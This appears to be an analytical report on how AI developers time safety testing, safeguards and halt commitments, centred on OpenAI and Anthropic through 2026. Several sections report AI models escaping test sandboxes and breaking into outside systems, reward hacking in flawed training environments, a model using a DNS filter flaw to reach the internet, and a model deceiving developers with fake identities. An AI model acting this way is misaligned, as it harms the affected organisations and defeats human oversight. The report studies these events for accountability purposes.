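A developer can also relax a rule without editing it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High capability in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's law on such frameworks.

The complaint concerned the framework's requirement, under the High standard, for safeguards against misalignment, meaning protection against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging the company's work. OpenAI had put safeguards against misuse in place to stop customers using the model for hacking, but according to the Midas Project, it released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

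OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it had called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it took the wording to require the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work toward a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, said he had read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

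OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't stay on task for more than a few hours would be bad at sabotage, however good it is at hacking. But OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently in the same document. It had no definitive proof that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, and treated it as High to be safe. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but there it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the model fell short, which favoured the launch. The safeguards required by the cybersecurity decision were ready, but if the Midas Project is right, those that a similarly cautious decision on autonomy would have required were not.

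It is up to California's attorney general to decide whether OpenAI broke the law. A comparison of framework versions, such as Zhu's, would have shown no change, which is a problem for anyone tracking lead times. OpenAI explained its reading in public, which allowed the Midas Project to challenge it. It would have been better to settle the rule's meaning before a model depended on it.

### Safeguards applied before anyone proved the need

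Developers have also erred on the side of caution. Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model needed this protection, and wrote that it might return to the lower standard if further tests showed the model didn't need it. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a plan for protecting such a model against misuse in four layers: access controls, real-time screening of requests and answers, later review of conversations, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided to put the enhanced protections on its next top model whatever the tests showed. All four layers were in place in May, after a lead time of seven months.

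Anthropic wrote in its report on ASL-3 that it "wanted to be prepared to apply these protections before they might actually be required" and that it expected to learn from running them. It couldn't have had the protections ready that early if it had started work when the worrying test results came in.

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach its High capability level in biology. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can use a computer by itself, and treated it as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also treated GPT-5 as High in biology that August and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity the following February, again without definitive evidence.

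These cases are good evidence that developers don't always interpret their test results in the way that demands the least of them. They are weaker evidence that developers would hold back a model whose safeguards were late, because in every case the main safeguards were ready and the launch went ahead. A company that has already built its safeguards loses little by declaring that it needs them. The activation of ASL-3 was also less voluntary than "precautionary" suggests, because the policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which by its own account had not shown that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

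Some of what was called ASL-3 also lacked the full protection. At launch, the filters that screened conversations with Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic had just removed the clause on sophisticated insiders from the security standard. Security staff made up 5.2% of its workforce, counting "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% the standard had anticipated. Anthropic later found that the platforms on which contractors rated its models' answers had unintentionally run without the filters, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought this was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but in February 2026 it changed its risk assessment from "very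 low" to "low".

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system that it had compared with five months of outside reports. Internal testing of this quality is also one of the measures that Anthropic plans to have when it reaches the research threshold. The testing was ready 35 days before Anthropic announced, on 10 November, that it had reached that threshold. If the work had taken until the deadline, the testing would have been ready 52 days after the announcement.

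## Testimony and incident reports on shortened tests and early readiness

Outsiders learn how long safety testing took mostly from employees who talk to journalists and from evaluators who describe the access they had. A developer's framework shows which tests it promised, and launch dates are public, but neither shows how much time the testing was given. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published long accounts of their own failures.

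### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, with fewer resources than before. The story, summarised in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), appeared as OpenAI prepared to release its reasoning model o3. Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" in the headline came from a current tester.

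Similar complaints had come up a year earlier. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cited the remark when the Financial Times story came out. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the testers had finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

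Anonymous newspaper sources are likely to be the unhappy ones, and outsiders can't check what they saw. But eight sources is a lot for a story like this, and OpenAI defended fast testing more than it denied the account. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company pointed to gains from automation, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the story, OpenAI published the framework that relies on automated tests with occasional in-depth reviews by experts.

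The comparison with GPT-4 also makes the cut in testing time look bigger than it was. OpenAI had said it spent those six months making GPT-4 safer as well as testing it, so they included time spent fixing problems. Testers of o3 could also reuse methods that their predecessors had to invent. Testing time fell by a factor of 26, from six months to one week, but the quality of testing did not necessarily fall by as much.

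### What a shorter test can miss

Automation can partly make up for shorter tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of a thousand. Testers who make 300 attempts have a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, and those who make 3,000 have a 95% chance. A computer can run the extra attempts overnight, so a test that takes fewer days may still include more attempts.

Testers need time to think of the right things to attempt. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. To draw out everything a model can do, testers may also have to train a copy of it on specialised material, such as biology data, which requires outside experts and a custom dataset. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind, but the newspaper found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder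 notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o, so it doesn't show what o3-mini could have done with the same training. No standard requires such training, and OpenAI said that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

A developer in a hurry may also test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training, and then release a later version. A former technical employee of OpenAI called this bad practice, while the company said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true, but confirming that the remaining training added nothing dangerous requires repeating at least some of the tests on the final version, which takes up the time that testing a checkpoint was supposed to save.

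The third problem affects lead time most directly. Even a quick, excellent test can come too late to be useful. In the worked timeline at the start of this report, safeguards take nine months to build. If a test ten days before launch finds that a model needs them, the developer can postpone the launch, restrict who gets the model or find fault with the test. If the same result had arrived six months earlier, engineers could have done much of the work by launch.

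Longer testing would not have caught every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring it. Running the old tests for another month would probably not have helped, because none of them covered these failures. OpenAI found them by using the model on a small scale while it could still withdraw it.

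### How long outside evaluators get

Named evaluators are better witnesses than anonymous employees, although they depend on developers for access and have a professional interest in getting more. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had tested o3 before release "in a relatively short time", using only simple software to help the model act on its own. It expected that more effort would have brought out higher performance. Its result was therefore closer to a minimum for o3's abilities than to the maximum needed for a safety decision.

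Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early checkpoint in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the launch on 5 February. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, since readers would otherwise have assumed that an outside check had gone well.

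Later in 2026, evaluators got longer and closer access, mainly to investigate incidents and internal practices rather than to approve launches. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, looking mostly at one week of activity, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). When Anthropic's models turned out to have broken into other companies' systems, Anthropic signed an agreement that gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

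In November OpenAI went further and signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is 24 person-months, compared with at most 18 person-days for the three-person visit by METR and Redwood. Apollo's team still can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

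These examples don't establish a trend, because the tasks are too different and developers publish no consistent series of testing times. To create such a series, a developer would only need to state for each release when its testers and outside evaluators got the model, which version they had, and when they submitted their results. It must already have these dates. After a few years, anyone could use them to check whether testing periods get shorter as rivals catch up.

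### Safety documents that arrived late

Companies sometimes release a model before publishing a record of its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it had meant to publish the document when the model became generally available. Critics found the document lacking in detail.

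OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". The framework it published the next day requires tests for frontier models, so how much testing a model must get depends on whether it is classified as one. OpenAI had a reasonable case for not classifying GPT-4.1 as a frontier model, since o3, released with a system card on 16 April, was more capable.

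Neither case shows that a company skipped its tests. The documents may just have taken longer to finish than the models. But until a document is published, outsiders have to rely on the company's own assurances about testing, and by then many people are using the model. If developers apply labels such as "experimental" and "not a frontier model" to more and more releases, they could test and document less without breaking any rule, which is the kind of drift Dekker described.

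California has since closed part of this gap with a law that requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Developers can no longer promise to publish the report later, but they can still dispute whether a model is new or frontier.

### Safeguards that did not cover the test

The Hugging Face incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this.

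OpenAI was already using suitable safeguards elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that software read the models' written reasoning to monitor many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but that OpenAI did not monitor these evaluations. The test models also lacked the instructions and controls that surround a model in ChatGPT. In a later experiment, adding the ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

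Some of this was unavoidable. Testers measuring how well a model can hack can't let its safeguards stop it from trying, but they can monitor it without distorting the result. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. It doesn't show how well the monitoring available in early July would have worked.

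Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained why nobody was watching by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was training runs and the internal use of its best models. Rationing an expensive safeguard this way fails for capability tests, even if it sounds sensible, because the test was supposed to measure how dangerous the model was, and OpenAI had relied on a guess about the result to decide how closely to watch it.

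OpenAI's framework also sets no deadline for safeguards on a research model that nobody plans to release and nobody has classified as Critical. Days after the incident became public, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have met the Critical definition. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about this. European law may have a similar gap, because its duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A model that can hack needs its safeguards ready before the first serious test of its hacking, which may be months before any launch.

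OpenAI also had warnings. The table combines dates from OpenAI's own account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Time before the breach of 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models reach the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance | About six weeks |
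| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue | Two weeks |
| 5 July | Staff opened a security incident after an internal service failed | They fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed testing | Six days |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the evaluations and traced the breach the next day | Eight days too late |

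The first row fits Vaughan's account, because only one team had the May observation and the people who decided in July that testing could resume did not understand what it meant. The second row is harder to excuse as a failure of communication, because the on-call staff had traced the activity to the models and still let them continue. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were, and a company that runs thousands of tests must see plenty of odd behaviour that leads nowhere. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less forgiving and called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

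For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The staff who responded on 27 June had found that the alarm was real, so this rule would have required them to pause if the alert counted as one of the most severe.

### Underestimated, or in a hurry?

By Pachocki's account, the lack of monitoring was an honest mistake about one model. Two OpenAI employees gave the New York Times a different account, which DT Next carried in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the incident, they had e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added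 no security measures.

This is the kind of evidence that Barkett and colleagues lacked when they compared AI companies with NASA. In an exchange about a particular safeguard, the people in charge gave the release date as their reason, and the reporters saw messages as well as hearing from the employees. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the employees are anonymous, the published account doesn't identify the models, and the executives may have had other reasons they didn't give. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has channels for raising them, but also that it needs to move faster on security.

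Both accounts can be true. Executives who think a model is harmless will see little reason to delay its tests, and executives who don't want a delay have a reason to keep believing the model is harmless. But the two accounts imply different remedies. If the only problem was underestimating the model's abilities, a better forecast would have been enough. If the release date decided the matter, someone with no stake in that date needed the power to insist on monitoring.

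In an interview with MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the known escapes were a single cluster in May and June, involving a few models under flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped (summarised in *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks*, 2026). He said the company now monitors all training runs. But on the day of the interview, OpenAI reported that its agents had reached the internet again, the first such case since it had taken preventive measures. Dropping the flawed procedures may have removed one cause of the escapes, but others evidently remained.

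It is also unclear who inside OpenAI is now responsible for spotting an underestimated model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and moved the work to other teams. OpenAI disputes this and says it has not disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

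### Anthropic's account of August 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The outside partner that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while telling the models that they had no internet access. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described what the company thought it had done wrong.

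Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the correct set-up of the test environment, when it needed several. Without the defence in depth that Rasmussen described, one fault was enough to let a model out of that environment, and the fault went unnoticed because nobody was monitoring for it. For most evaluations, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, and only afterwards.

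In April, before it knew of any incident, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their earlier work. Because the decision delayed product work, it counts against the idea that commercial pressure always prevails. "What this work missed was evaluations", Anthropic wrote, above all those run by third parties. Rasmussen's theory predicts that gaps will survive where nobody notices them, and gaps in a test run on a partner's computers are easy to miss.

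Anthropic also reported that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. These environments set a model tasks and reward success, and a badly built one can reward cheating. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and restored the flagged ones only once someone had fixed them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. After its own incident, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions.

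To see what careless vetting could lead to, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked systems outside its test environment, and none of the company's public models behaved as badly. The experiment supports the claim that vetting matters, but it can't show how much harm the freeze prevented, because a training run in which every environment is flawed is far worse than one in which 10% are.

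This account comes from Anthropic, which has a reputation to protect. Its admissions are more believable than the suggestion that its precautions may have prevented something worse, because it had little to gain by inventing the admissions. They also came late. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted in a letter that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The office put the longest delay in detection at about three months. Anthropic then found a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed for about seven months.

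A longer gap affected the filters against biological weapons described in the previous section, which were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web. For those eleven months, Anthropic believed the safeguard was in place while some of its models were running without it. Nobody seems to have made a false declaration, but the effect on the margin was the same as declaring the safeguard ready too early.

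Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious either. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. The company has now added one. As with the failures OpenAI saw in its long-running model, testers had not thought to test this situation, and a longer schedule helps only if they use the time to think of new tests.

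Anthropic rushed its first investigation, a July search of about 141,000 transcripts, so that it could disclose the incidents soon. It concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after slower work showed that the models had tended to disregard strong evidence that the systems were real. The company wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. The quick search had also missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents as serious.

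## Commitments to stop and how they fared

A halt rule is a developer's promise to avoid danger by stopping work if its safeguards are late, until they are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their rules when their models were far from the thresholds for the most severe risks, so for some years the promises were easy to keep. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise, and OpenAI built a model that its own rule appeared to cover.

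### Exceptions that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI had already written exceptions that applied if a rival was less careful. GovAI traces how Anthropic's exception grew between the first and second versions of its policy. OpenAI added its marginal-risk clause six months after Anthropic's second version.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
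| What the rival has to do | Scale up so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent (Anthropic's example) | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| Can the developer act on a forecast? | Yes, in an "extreme emergency" | Yes | No, it has to confirm that this has happened |
| What it owes in return | AI has to be useful in stopping the rival | A serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate | A public announcement, safeguards stronger than the rival's and no meaningful rise in overall risk |

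The 2023 exception was for emergencies. Anthropic changed it in a 2024 footnote, after which ordinary competition could qualify, because a careless rival only had to be close to a threshold. GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, but many readers took the commitment to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

OpenAI's clause is stricter, though looser than the company's announcement suggested. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but under the framework itself, the rival only has to develop one for the clause to apply. It would be hard to confirm rigorously what safeguards surround a model that nobody outside the rival company has seen.

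The duty to stay more protective than the rival stops two developers with this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because the one with weaker safeguards isn't allowed to use the clause. But both can still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that has promised nothing.

The condition about overall risk is easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose that a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and that each further unprotected model adds one percentage point. Three developers could each decide that one point is not a meaningful increase, and together they would raise the risk to 13%. (These figures are invented.)

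Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the marginal-risk clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The clause's conditions don't apply to this step, so a careless rival could lower what counts as sufficient without OpenAI announcing anything.

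### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in a blog post that the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others argue that the old commitment was stronger than "implied" suggests. Their argument has some support, since Anthropic stated outright in the 2023 policy that it would pause training if a model reached the policy's warning threshold before the security measures were ready.

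Anthropic gave two main reasons. One was the collective action problem described in the opening section. The other was that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second argument depends on how large the lead is and how long the pause lasts, so it is strong against stopping for a year but much weaker against stopping for two weeks.

The other reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the new policy, the main consequence was a duty to pursue goals in its own safety plan. This fits the argument about incentives, though nobody can know whether Anthropic would have made the same declaration if that had meant stopping. The declaration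 was easier to make because it no longer stopped anything, as critics of the change had feared.

Karnofsky also gave a practical defence, according to GovAI. He said the ASL-3 protections had taken a great deal of work to develop, and he claimed that Level 5, on the scale the research institute RAND uses to grade the security of model weights, isn't currently possible. If so, a company that had promised Level 5 would be promising to stop indefinitely. That is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but it is less convincing for Level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic also moved Level 4 from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

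Several things replaced the commitment:

- Anthropic promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.
- It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals. It wrote that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company, but they are not hard commitments.
- It publishes the Risk Reports described earlier. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that rivals create the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.
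- If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided that the cost is similar.

GovAI notes that the change also reversed Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Both policies lead to the same safeguards when companies know what their rivals are doing. When they don't, which is common in a secretive industry, the new policy leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old one did.

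### GovAI's qualified approval

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI commentary, disliked the change at first. They worried that Anthropic would become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable risk while defending the release would not get the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would make the same change without publishing Risk Reports.

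They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception for rivals, which would give it a reason to argue that it contributed little to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

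This comparison leaves out a more modest promise, such as a 30-day pause with a public explanation, after which Anthropic would decide again. That would have harmed the company much less than an open-ended halt and still have warned everybody else. Williams and Freund suggest other unilateral commitments that Anthropic could realistically have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. They also think a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

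In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which had always been the case. The old commitment mattered because it was meant to bind the company when pausing looked unattractive, and the new sentence does not do that.

### OpenAI's halt rule

OpenAI kept its rule, in which it promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that threshold if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

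The halt rule requires safeguards to be "specified", so OpenAI can satisfy it by deciding what they are without building them. Building them falls under its separate requirement to protect a Critical model during development. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

Astra arrived sixteen months later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level.

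| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls | 0 |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra jobs and its largest planned training run were still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | 21 |
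| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | 25 |
| 3 September | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers | 27 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes clear that the large run was for future versions of Astra, so the version released in September did not depend on it. The company wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had published no planned date, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was.

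The designation was based on solid tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it.

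### Whether OpenAI kept the rule

OpenAI has not reported halting all development of Astra. Whether the rule required a halt depends on when it began to apply and when OpenAI specified the safeguards.

If the rule applies only once OpenAI has designated a model as Critical, it began on 1 September, when the safeguards already existed and there was no reason left to halt. That would make the rule nearly useless, because the company could always finish its safeguards before designating the model. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level need additional safeguards during development, which gives some support to an earlier date. On that reading, the stricter regime began by 7 August.

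Critics argued that the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in already met the Critical definition. If they were right, then before it tested Astra, OpenAI had already reached the point at which it had promised to halt.

It is also unclear when OpenAI specified the safeguards. On 7 August it listed controls it was putting in place, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. On 18 August it wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. A defender of the company could argue that it had specified enough by 7 August to satisfy the halt rule on the day it applied. A critic could reply that a list in a blog post is not a standard, and that the company was still working out its requirements while smaller-scale training continued.

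OpenAI has responded by describing its actions as what the framework requires. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, in line with the framework. Fortune (2026) interpreted the same document as a commitment to pause development, though the word in the document is "halt". On 1 September OpenAI added that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release, but it did not explain how it had met the halt rule.

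*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, anticipated this problem. It criticized OpenAI for not saying how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism holds up well, because it is difficult to show that OpenAI broke a rule that doesn't define a halt, a Critical standard or when the clock starts.

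OpenAI arguably followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. The purpose was to avoid developing a very dangerous model without protection, and OpenAI stopped the jobs that lacked protection and let the protected ones continue. It also accepted real burdens, including monitoring that, by its estimate, uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. But it judged its own work job by job, which a reader of the framework would not have expected from the word "halt".

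The episode also shows that OpenAI had no lead time left, because its safeguards weren't finished before it reached the threshold. OpenAI wrote the rule in April 2025 without a Critical standard, and it was still defining its security requirements when Astra's test results came in, although it had strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February 2026. The large run restarted three weeks after the warning. Either most of the work was done before the warning, or OpenAI set a bar that it could reach in three weeks. The company hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell which.

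### Were the safeguards good enough?

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

A refusal rate of 91.5% was too low for OpenAI to rely on refusals alone. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. In practice, tricks aren't independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, such as filters and account monitoring.

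In late September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations "at a higher rate" than earlier OpenAI models (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In some of them it invented fake identities to deceive software developers. According to The Next Web, the testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, so the result measures the model's tendencies, not the protection customers get. Astra also often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it made no such attempts in the company's own test. Two careful tests of the same tendency gave opposite results, which is a reason to want more than two days between designation and launch.

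### The framework that has not appeared

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It told reporters that it was rewriting a document which mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). (It had in fact replaced most of the 2023 text in April 2025.)

The new version does not seem to have appeared by 18 November, three months later. That day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes its current procedure. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Staff write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This may well be better than the old procedure, but a company can change a procedure described in a post without issuing a new version, so nobody could count the changes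 as Zhu counted those in the frameworks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* predates the August promise and explains how OpenAI's practices fit the law in California and the European Union, so it is not the missing document either.

In section 4.4 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it released a Critical model under the old version. An expectation isn't a promise, and publishing the safeguards in blog posts was much better than saying nothing. The missing update matters more for biology and for AI that improves itself, which have the same halt rule, because OpenAI's posts in August and September were mainly about hacking. If a model reaches Critical in one of those two categories next, the argument about what counts as specified will start again.

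### Stops that followed incidents

In 2026 both companies also stopped work when no halt rule clearly required it. The two-week pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August is the hardest to classify. It covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) on the latest models intended for release. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later the company wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. The second account is more specific and fits the order of events better.

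An incident on 20 September caused that month's pause. An internal model that OpenAI was training had to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a weakness in the filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

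If this alert was in the most severe class, staff missed OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for pausing by about two hours. The failure was in pausing; monitoring had improved a great deal since July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice a break-in.

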